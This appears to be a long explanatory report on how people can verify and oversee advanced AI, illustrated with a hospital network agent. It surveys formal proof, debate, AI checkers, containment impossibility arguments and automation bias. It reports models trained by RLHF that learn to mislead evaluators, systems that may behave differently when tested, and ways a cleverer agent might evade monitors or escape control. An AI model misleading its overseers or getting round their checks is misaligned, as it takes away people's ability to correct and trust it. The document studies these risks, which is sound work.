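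$$\text{written: } (x-1)(x+1)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{correct: } (x-1)^2(x+1)$$

Astra returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, but its written proof used an incorrect factorisation. Someone who knew only that the Lean code had compiled might have concluded that the written proof was right. A limited check, such as substituting $x = 0$, would have exposed the error, because the polynomial equals 1 there and the written factorisation gives −1.

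The same thing can happen in much more important work. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the flow of fluids always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million prize. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17. OpenAI released a paper and a Lean proof together.

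Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with the Lean code and found that they diverge. At one point the paper bounds a function and its first $m$ derivatives by using $m+4$ derivatives of another function, while the Lean code needs $m+5$, so it proves something weaker. At another point both the bound and the method of reaching it differ. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code gives no assurance that the paper is right, so the paper needs the same peer review as any other, though they do not claim that it is wrong. They also prove that no program could resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, although this leaves open how well people or programs can translate a particular paper.

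Hansen himself thinks the Lean code contains a genuine solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the discrepancy matters little to somebody who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters a lot to a mathematician who wants to understand why it is true or reuse an intermediate result from the paper.

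A formal proof also does not show that a result is new. In August, OpenAI published ten results from an internal model, each with a Lean proof, and said there had been no progress on the main problems for at least a decade. Scientific American reported that experts spent days on the nearly 250-page document and concluded that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Finding this out required people who knew the literature.

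#### The results without a formal proof

More than half of the main results in the October release have no Lean proof, so they depend on the older kind of checking. One day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated the central argument of one and a construction on which the other two depended. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, repairing proofs and correcting claims. OpenAI says an internal audit found the sign error, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae cites a Scientific American report that outside experts found it.

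Only three of the 722 have been withdrawn, but people have not checked most of the others, so the low number does not show that they are correct. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that Kevin Buzzard, who works on number theory and Lean, looked at thirty manuscripts close to his own field and thought seven were relevant, and that only one had a formal proof. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems.

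A reader who can't check a proof might rely on the model's track record, but that record has to include the failures. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems the model did not solve, and OpenAI says there are thousands. The number of times the model claimed a proof and was wrong, as a share of all its claims, would be even more useful, because a reader who trusts the model would face that error rate.

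Expert checking can also take a long time. In late October, OpenAI said that its model had proved part of another Millennium Prize problem, concerning the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, and that the committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it. Outsiders cannot check the proof until it is released.

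Outside mathematics, most research has no equivalent of Lean. Ding and colleagues examined 24 AI systems that carry out research. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but only 38% had public random seeds or execution records, which a reviewer would need to reproduce a run. Developers reported a method of checking that a result was new for only 38% of the systems. The researchers caution that a second reader agreed less often with their coding of novelty than with their coding of released material, so the novelty figure is rough.

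In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, and had the papers' original authors judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol turned out similarly. Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail at research. But the reviewers were unusually well qualified, since they had already worked on the same questions. The study therefore shows that people can judge such work when they could have done it themselves, and leaves open how a less qualified reader would have judged the same results.

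### Debate

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise systems whose work they could not judge unaided. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes one of the best-known methods, in which two AI systems give different answers to the same question. They take turns making short statements, each defending its own answer or attacking the other's, and a human judge then decides which system was more truthful and useful. One wins exactly when the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

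Suppose the hospital's agent wants to merge two networks and the engineer can't tell whether this is safe. One system argues that it is. A second system replies that the merger would expose the intensive-care servers, and when the first denies this, the second points to a specific firewall rule. The engineer then only has to check that rule, rather than understand the whole design.

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to show how much this could achieve in principle. Let $V$ be a check that the judge can carry out quickly, $x$ the question, and $w$ a piece of evidence. With a single adviser, the judge can confirm a "yes" if some piece of evidence passes the check:

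$$\exists w:\; V(x,w) = 1$$

Problems of this kind make up the class NP, and Cole's factors are evidence in this sense. In a debate the statements $y_1, y_2, \dots$ alternate between the two sides, and the first side can win if

$$\exists y_1\,\forall y_2\,\exists y_3 \cdots:\; V(x, y_1, y_2, \dots, y_n) = 1$$

The first side can make an opening statement and then answer whatever the second side replies, turn after turn, until the judge's check comes out in the first side's favour. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, such debates can settle every problem in PSPACE. That class contains everything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

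Debate reduces the judge's work because the judge follows only one path through the argument. If every claim rests on ten smaller claims, and each of those on ten more, then after six levels there are a million basic claims. The judge needs to examine only one of them, because each side steers the debate towards the point where it thinks the other is weakest.

The theorem assumes that both sides play perfectly and that the judge gets the final check right. For the hardest problems in PSPACE, perfect play would require far more computation than any real system could perform. If the honest side is good but not perfect, it may detect that an answer is wrong and still be unable to show where the error is.

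#### Arguments with a hidden flaw

Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. A dishonest debater presents a long argument that contains a mistake, without necessarily knowing where it is. The honest debater can tell that the conclusion is false but can't find the mistake either. If one of the argument's hundred steps is faulty and the honest debater has to challenge a step at random, the judge will find the challenged step sound ninety-nine times out of a hundred. In those cases, the dishonest debater appears to have survived a fair challenge.

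The judge could distrust every argument that is too long to examine in full, but would then also reject many true conclusions that only long arguments support. Neither policy distinguishes a sound argument from one whose flaw nobody can find, which the debate was supposed to do.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the rules of debate to deal with this. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, says how probable each smaller claim is instead of having to find the flaw. The prover then disputes one of these estimates, and the debate moves on to that claim. A prover that doesn't know where its own argument fails has no good way to choose which estimate to dispute, so it no longer benefits from a flaw that nobody can find. The paper proves that an honest debater can win with about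 as much computation as its opponent uses.

Their proof requires the argument to be stable, which roughly means that small errors in the estimates must not change the conclusion much. Long chains of reasoning are often unstable. Suppose a conclusion needs all of a hundred independent steps to hold, and the estimator gives each step a probability of 99% when the truth is 100%. The conclusion then gets a probability of about 37% ($0.99^{100}$), although it is certain. An argument supported by many separate pieces of evidence is much more stable. This limits the result, but perhaps less than it appears, because formal proof is most feasible for long deductive chains.

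### Experiments with judges

Early experiments on debate were encouraging. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges who read a debate chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had only the question. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive without retraining them, for example by generating several versions of each statement and using the one that a model rated most convincing. This made the judges more accurate, as supporters of debate would hope.

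These judges lacked information, though, rather than skill. They could have answered the questions themselves if they had read the story. The software also marked which of the debaters' quotations came from the text, and this limited check may explain part of the gain.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested debate on tasks where only the debaters could see a source text, and on tasks without this gap in information, including mathematics, coding and logic. The debaters and judges were all AI models, and the judges were weaker. Debate beat "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong, on every type of task. It clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only when the judge could not see the source text, and results on the other tasks were mixed. Those other tasks are more relevant to an overseer who cannot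 follow a research proof, because that overseer lacks skill, not information, and the evidence for debate on them is weaker.

Later studies with people have had mixed results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 on which they already held strong views. Debate improved their accuracy by about 10% compared with a single adviser. People with mainstream beliefs improved more than sceptics, but debate also moved some sceptics towards the correct answer.

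Recchia and colleagues (2025) were more pessimistic in *Confirmation bias*. They told participants that a model was usually but not always right, and tested simple ways to help them decide when to trust it. None had an overall advantage. In one study, arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong, but in another, people who researched online became more confident in the model's answer even when it was mistaken. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier, more hopeful experiment and concluded that the people in it had probably done well because they knew things that the model did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

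Their most useful suggestion is to compare any method with simply believing the system. Suppose an AI system answers yes-or-no questions and is right 90% of the time. A judge who overturns half of its wrong answers, and also overturns one in ten of its right ones, ends up with

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.86$$

The judge has caught half of the errors and still made the overall result worse. As the system gets more accurate, she must overturn it more carefully just to break even. Adding a human judge therefore doesn't automatically improve the result, but the hospital may still be right to let her overrule the system, because the errors she catches may matter far more than the ones she introduces.

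#### Persuasion

A system's work is also harder to judge if the system is good at persuading people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) studied a standard training method that rewards a model for answers people approve of. Although nobody had asked the model to deceive anyone, its answers after training convinced people more often without being correct more often. People working under time limits became more likely to accept wrong answers, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming tasks.

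*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) found a similar trade-off in experiments with nearly 77,000 people. The training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive on political issues also tended to make their claims less accurate. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) reported that AI systems were more persuasive than champion human debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

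This seems to conflict with Khan and colleagues' finding that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate judgements. The most likely explanation is that each debater faces an equally persuasive opponent, so their persuasive skill partly cancels out and the judgement depends more on which side is right. If so, the worst arrangement is also the most common one, in which a single system does the work and then explains to a person why the work is good. But persuading people to donate money differs from convincing a careful reviewer that a false proof is correct, so the donation result does not measure how often experts would be fooled.

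### AI systems that check other AI systems

Another AI system might be able to judge work that people can't. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained to criticise code written by AI. For naturally occurring mistakes, reviewers preferred its criticisms to those of human contractors 63% of the time, but the model also invented bugs. People working with the model caught about as many real bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

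Such help can work at a much higher level, as in the comparison of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues told Astra they were concerned about a particular lemma and asked it to find discrepancies. In under three and a half minutes, Astra identified the lines of code and the page of the paper where the two diverged. Its agreement that something was wrong would have been weak evidence on its own, since the question invited that answer. The line numbers were much more useful because Bastounis and colleagues could compare those lines with the paper by hand, although they describe this work as delicate and very time-consuming.

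An AI checker is therefore most useful when it reports an error that a person can confirm. If it reports that it has found no errors, the person has nothing to look up and has to decide how far to trust the checker. That depends on how often it misses things, and especially on whether it misses the same things as the system it is checking. If $A$ and $B$ are two checkers, the chance that an error gets past both is

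$$P(A \text{ misses}) \times P(B \text{ misses} \mid A \text{ has missed})$$

Suppose two checkers, $A$ and $B$, each miss 10% of errors. If they fail independently, only 1% of errors get past both. If $B$ misses half of the errors that $A$ misses, 5% get through, and if they miss exactly the same errors, the second check adds nothing. A person who sees that both checkers approved the work can't tell which of these cases applies.

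Existing models share many mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. Using a second company's model as a checker is still better than asking a system to approve its own work, but it is less independent than it looks. Ding and colleagues mention an early example from chemistry, in which GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated the output of a system built on GPT-4.

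Some researchers would use a chain of checkers to oversee systems far beyond human ability. People would verify a modest system, which would oversee a slightly stronger one, and so on. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) estimated how well this might work by having AI models of different strengths play games against each other, with one side as the overseer. They rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a gap of 400 points normally means that the stronger player wins ten games in eleven. With that gap between the first overseer and the final system, they estimated the following rates of successful oversight, even with the best number of intermediate steps.

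| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players look for a hidden liar | 13.5% |
| Finding a flaw planted in code | 10.0% |
| War game | 9.4% |

Even debate, the most successful method, did about as well as guessing at random between two answers, and the rates fall further as the gap widens. The games are artificial, and real overseers might have advantages that the games leave out, such as unlimited time. Still, the figures cast serious doubt on the assumption that a chain of AI overseers can be made as long as necessary.

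However long the chain is, it has to end in something that a person can verify without relying on the systems in it. In formal mathematics, an AI system may find the proof and another may translate it into Lean, but the kernel that checks it is a small program that people have read, and programmers have written independent versions of it. The only other thing to check is the statement of the theorem, which a mathematician can read. An experiment can also end the chain, if people measure the outcome properly. Ding and colleagues describe an automated laboratory that was reported to have made dozens of new compounds, but other scientists questioned how it had identified them.

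No single check of this kind exists for the hospital's five-year plan, but the engineer can create some. She can ask the agent, or another AI system, to turn the plan into predictions that can be tested soon, for instance that by March the second-floor wards will keep running if a certain server fails. She can then switch the server off at a quiet time in March. If the wards kept running, she would learn about that failure and perhaps some similar ones, but not about failures that neither she nor the AI systems had predicted. For those, she would still need someone who could have designed the network.

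## Is there a proof that people cannot control a superior intelligence?

More tests like the one in March might narrow the gaps in what the engineer knows, but some researchers argue that mathematics rules out reliable control of any system much cleverer than people. The Max Planck Society publicized one such argument in a press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as something smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. If there were a proof that nobody could control one, the only remaining question would be whether to build it.

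### The halting problem

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind the press release, shows that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether running the program on that input would harm people.

1. Suppose that the procedure exists, and call it Harm.
2. Take any program P. Write a second program, Q, that runs P in isolation and then, if P ever finishes, does something harmful, such as wiping a ward's drug charts.
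3. Q does harm if P finishes, and does none if P runs for ever.
4. Applying Harm to Q would therefore reveal whether P ever finishes, and P could be any program at all.
5. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program. So Harm does not exist.

The task in the last step is the halting problem. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) adapts Turing's reasoning to AI. Suppose someone had a verifier that could determine whether any AI system always behaves acceptably. A programmer could then build a system that runs the verifier on its own code, misbehaves if the verdict is "acceptable", and behaves well if it isn't. Either verdict about this system would be wrong.

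Rice's theorem, from 1953, applies to harm and to every other property of what programs do, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. No procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs in general to a superintelligence by assuming that it could run any program a computer can run, on input as complex as the state of the world. Predicting whether it will do harm would then require solving the halting problem. They conclude that no algorithm can contain a superintelligence, if containing it means stopping it when it would do harm and otherwise letting it run.

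In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues more broadly that people cannot fully control advanced AI, and that they can make it safer but never completely safe. Alfonseca and colleagues report that he had earlier advised never letting an AI out of confinement. Much depends on the words "fully" and "completely". Alfonseca and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war, yet people still use their phones. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but their doubt does not follow from the theorem. They also accept that an approximate procedure could have an arbitrarily small error rate, though not zero.

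### Choosing which programs to run

The main reply to the theorem is that engineers need to know about particular programs, not all of them. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

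An example from Alfonseca and colleagues supports this reply. A "busy beaver" is a very simple program that writes as many symbols as any program of its size can write before stopping. No algorithm can identify busy beavers of every size, but people have settled some sizes. When the paper appeared, about forty programs with five internal states were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

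Engineers can also refuse to run any program they cannot show to be safe. The theorem rules out a checker that always returns a correct yes or no, but it allows one that returns "safe" when it finds a proof and "unknown" otherwise. Rice's theorem does not cover how a program is written, so the checker can look there for conditions that are sufficient for safety. For example, a program with no instruction that reaches the network can't send anything over it, as long as the computer works as specified. Some harmless programs will always be marked "unknown", and it is an engineering question how many of those a hospital would want to run.

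Alfonseca and colleagues think this would limit AI too much, because problems like epidemics and climate change need systems too general for today's verification methods. CSER answers that a system could be better than people at everything they routinely do without running arbitrary programs. This answer is now a bit harder to rely on because AI agents write and run new code as part of ordinary work. The hospital could still send that code through the checker first, but the agent would get less done.

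*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) gives an example of this drawback, citing work by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian on attacks that manipulate the context in which an agent reads a request. In that work, fixed rules either let the attacks through or block legitimate requests. Despite its title, the paper accepts that the computational results do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

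Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, tries to rule out these ways around an impossibility proof. Real computers are finite, so in principle one could check everything a given machine might do. He replies that a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 rules out a general method for certifying a property across all finite machines, and that a system that rewrites itself may turn into any of them. He also proves that no algorithm can always tell in advance whether a safe system will still be safe after its next change. He argues that a second AI would not help as a supervisor, because it would have to be just as general and would need its own supervisor.

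These results are about predicting every possible successor. The hospital could instead stop its agent from changing itself until someone has checked the particular new version, and keep the old one if the check fails. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a fixed system can have a certificate at a single moment, though finding it may take an impractical amount of computation. In his point about supervisors, he also assumes that a supervisor has to understand everything the system does. The kernel that checks Lean proofs is a counterexample, since it can reject a bad proof from a system of any ability.

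### Trained networks

Training a large neural network adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs are good. The result is a particular program that no one designed to be easy to analyse, so it isn't obvious that CSER's reply applies to the systems people actually build.

Their difficulty does not come from the halting problem. Melo and colleagues point out that an ordinary network performs a fixed amount of computation each time it runs, so it always finishes. Its input also has a fixed maximum length, so someone could in principle decide the property by trying every input. This is impossible in practice, because an input of $L$ bits has $2^L$ possible values. A page of 3,000 characters takes about 24,000 bits, so the number of possible pages has more than 7,000 digits.

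Melo and colleagues suggest putting a filter after the network instead. A second program, the judge, checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. The combined system then always meets the judge's standard, whatever happens inside the network. In the hospital, the judge could reject every command addressed to the intensive-care servers.

Melo and colleagues acknowledge two remaining difficulties. The first is that somebody has to write the judge, which is easy for a rule like "no commands to these servers" and very hard for "nothing that harms a patient". The second is that an agent runs its network repeatedly. A judge of single outputs doesn't cover the combined effect of a thousand outputs, and the loop may never end. Melo and colleagues would force the agent to stop after a set number of steps, which makes its behaviour decidable again but not necessarily practical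 to check.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more ambitious filter with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, according to the model, the system meets the specification, or puts a reliable bound on the probability that it fails to.

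For the hospital, the specification might be that no ward loses its drug charts for more than a minute. The world model would be a map of the servers and the wards that depend on them, and the verifier would have to approve each command before the agent could carry it out. Nobody would need to understand the agent, or even the proof, because a small kernel could check the proof, as in Lean.

Even with a flawless proof, a ward can still lose its charts if the map leaves out an old server in the basement. This is Andrew Dickson's main objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory formally checked software for the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but their guarantee covered software bugs, not whether the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes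 only about a fifth of the failure risk to software. Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal just moves the problem, because someone now has to show that the world model matches the world.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the proposal by distinguishing accurate models from exact ones. A model that gives the length of a restart only as zero to ten minutes is vague, but if that range is correct, a proof based on it holds for every restart. Vagueness makes the verifier reject more actions, but it doesn't make the verifier approve dangerous ones. Engineers can also compare the model with what is happening and switch to a simpler backup system when the two diverge.

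Dalrymple and colleagues show in a footnote how uncertainty about the model weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

over $n$ steps. With $\epsilon$ at one in a million, this gives the hospital's agent at least 99% for a day of 10,000 actions, but less than 3% for a whole year. The true probability could be much higher, but the proof wouldn't show it. That is a strong argument for short guarantees that someone renews often, which the defenders also recommend.

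The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. Dickson is persuasive about broad specifications. He argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, researchers managed to simulate twenty minutes of one very simple cell. But Dalrymple and colleagues also list much narrower targets, such as a machine that provably can't synthesise certain known pathogens, or one that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. These look feasible and are closer to the barrier that the hospital needs.

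### Foreseeing the win but not the moves

Another argument for pessimism does not rely on a theorem about computers. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew that it would try to win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, from an online reference work that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to write, names this kind of uncertainty after the novelist Vernor Vinge. As people grow more confident in a chess program's strength, they are surer of the result and less sure of the next move.

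If a system has the aims people want, they can expect good results without approving each step, much as a patient can trust a surgeon. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* extends the idea to agents that build other agents. The builder can't foresee everything its successor will do, so it has to judge the design on other grounds. But if the system's aims conflict with people's, people should expect to lose in some way they haven't thought of. If the engineer lists ten ways around the cut in the network and blocks them all, she has mostly learned that an agent no cleverer than she is would have trouble getting out.

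How much superior intelligence helps depends on how much room the situation leaves to use it. A strong chess engine can beat most people even after giving up a piece. But with only a king against a king and queen, even the strongest engine will lose to a beginner who knows the standard method. In noughts and crosses, nobody can beat a careful child.

Controlling a cleverer system therefore means putting it in something like the lone king's position. People know all the rules of chess, but they don't know all the rules of a hospital network, because its software almost certainly has flaws nobody has found and its staff can be persuaded. Vingean uncertainty makes it likely that a much cleverer opponent would find a way through a complicated barrier. It gives much less reason to expect this with a simple barrier, such as an unplugged cable.

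### Ashby's law

People sometimes cite the law of requisite variety, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s, to argue that a controller must be as complex as whatever it controls. *The Verification Gap*, for example, claims that effective safety checks must be as complex as the systems they oversee.

The law itself is more modest. Suppose there are $d$ possible disturbances and the controller has $r$ possible responses. Suppose also that under any one response, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes. Then

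$$\text{number of outcomes} \ge \frac{d}{r}$$

The proof is short. With twelve disturbances and three responses, the controller must use the same response for at least four of the disturbances, and each of those leads to a different outcome. To bring about the same outcome every time, the controller would need twelve responses.

The second assumption often fails in practice. A thermostat has two responses, on and off, but it can handle a wide variety of weather because its owner cares only about the temperature. If the engineer cuts the agent's connection, none of 10,000 different harmful commands can reach the servers, so one response is enough for all of them.

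She has also lost the agent's useful work. To block only the harmful commands, she has to tell harmful commands from useful ones, and the variety she needs grows quickly. Ashby's law therefore explains why crude control is easier than selective control, but it doesn't require a controller as complex as the system.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose, finally, that people give up on proof and rely on experience. If an agent fails with probability $p$ each time, independently of the other times, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

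$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To support a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, the hospital needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. Its agent takes 10,000 actions a day, so it would complete that many in a month. But a rate of 1 in 100,000 would still allow a failure every ten days. To support a rate of no more than one serious failure in ten years, the hospital would need thirty years without one.

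Safety engineers have long faced this problem. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall that they took it up because some safety-critical systems needed a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. By the same formula, a single copy would have to run without failure for about 340,000 years to show this. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded that such requirements are often near or beyond the limit of what engineers can demonstrate.

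Engineers rarely trust a design only because it has not failed yet. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that the rate later fell below 0.4% as theory improved. Engineers could trust a new bridge without watching it for centuries because they understood why it stood up. No comparable theory exists for large neural networks.

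The formula also assumes that the failure rate stays the same and that the trials resemble real use. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has driven a million miles safely. If other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, those miles no longer represent the conditions the car faces.

An adaptive system makes both assumptions harder to defend, even when its surroundings stay the same. An agent that learns from its work, or whose developer updates it, is not quite the system that produced the record, so strictly speaking the count starts again at zero. New models arrive every few months, so nobody can collect thirty years of evidence about one version. If the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, 300,000 test runs support a bound only on its failures in tests. An attacker will also look for the inputs on which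 the agent fails, however rare they are in ordinary use.

### What is proved and what is only likely

There is no proof that people cannot control a superior intelligence, although there is a proof that no procedure can sort all possible programs into harmful and harmless ones. A proof covering every superior intelligence seems impossible, because some forms of control don't depend on who is cleverer. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI system whose only possible action is to submit proofs to a theorem prover. However intelligent the system became, it could not add a false theorem to the prover's library unless the prover had a flaw.

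The statistical result is also sound, given its assumptions. It means that testing alone will not show in any reasonable time that a powerful agent's failures are as rare as people require aircraft failures to be, but it does not show that the agent's failures are common.

It seems very likely, though not certain, that people would lose control of a much cleverer agent with wide access and aims that conflict with theirs. The likelihood depends on how much access the agent has, whether it can run its own code, how often it changes and what it is trying to do. The hospital can decide the agent's access and whether it can run its own code, and can partly decide how often it changes. The more tightly the hospital restricts these, the less work the agent can take over from the human administrators.

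## How well do people oversee AI when they are put in charge of it?

Somebody has to watch what the hospital's agent can still do, no matter how tightly the hospital restricts it. Psychologists have studied jobs like the engineer's for more than forty years, at first mostly in industrial plants and aircraft.

### Older findings

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes the basic difficulty of overseeing a machine. Designers automate a process because they expect a machine to run it better than a person, then ask a person to check that the machine is running it properly. That person also gets the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, which tend to include emergencies. Watching a machine gives little practice at those tasks, and people are bad at staying alert for something that rarely happens.

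Later researchers studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to miss problems it does not flag. A pilot may follow a false warning, or overlook a fault because there was no warning. The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* cites classic flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made such errors about 55% of the time even when they had the information needed to catch the problem.

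Wrong AI suggestions can mislead doctors too. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that when a system is nearly always right, it is rational for the person overseeing it to attend to something else. If nothing goes wrong for a while, people become less careful, which psychologists call "learned carelessness". A better system can therefore make people worse at reviewing its output. In a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua, also described in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, recruiters with a high-quality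 AI system read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters whose system was deliberately imperfect.

In 2026 Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School used the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny. People in their experiments solved reasoning puzzles with an assistant that the researchers had secretly set up to answer some questions wrongly. They did better than people working alone when the assistant was right and worse when it was wrong. The participants were neither trained to catch its errors nor put in charge of it, so a professional overseer might accept fewer wrong answers, although the radiologists were professionals as well.

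Governments kept writing human oversight into their rules for AI. Ben Green reviewed 41 policy documents in 2022 and, as Sterz and colleagues report, criticised them for assuming an ability to oversee AI that the evidence doesn't support. A human reviewer can also make a flawed system look acceptable. Green wanted institutions to show that people can oversee a particular system before relying on that oversight, which seems reasonable.

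### Does adding a person improve the result?

A person may improve the outcome overall even if the AI system sometimes misleads them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested whether this happens on average by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI system's suggestion, which is close to what an overseer does.

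Vaccaro and colleagues express each comparison as Hedges' $g$, which apart from a small correction is

$$g = \frac{\text{average score of the combination} - \text{average score of the comparison group}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Combinations of people and AI systems did better on average than people alone ($g = 0.64$), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone ($g = -0.23$, 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). Here $g$ is the difference in average performance in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores vary.

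The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI system performed better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed either alone ($g = 0.46$). When the AI system was better, the combination did worse than the system alone ($g = -0.54$). One team used the same experimental design for several tasks, and two of those tasks show this contrast.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
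|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust their own judgement over an AI system's. If so, the people who most need the system's help are also the worst at judging when to overrule it.

The average loss is less certain than the pattern behind it. Recchia and colleagues note that the studies from 2022 and 2023 show no overall effect on their own. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) again found a loss in an almost entirely different set of experiments, all with generative AI. People working with AI scored 0.53 above people alone, but 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most of the experiments never tested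 the AI alone. AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction for the paper, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage.

Neither analysis shows that the hospital should do without its engineer. An average score usually counts all errors equally, and the few she catches could be the ones that would have injured a patient.

### Losing the skill

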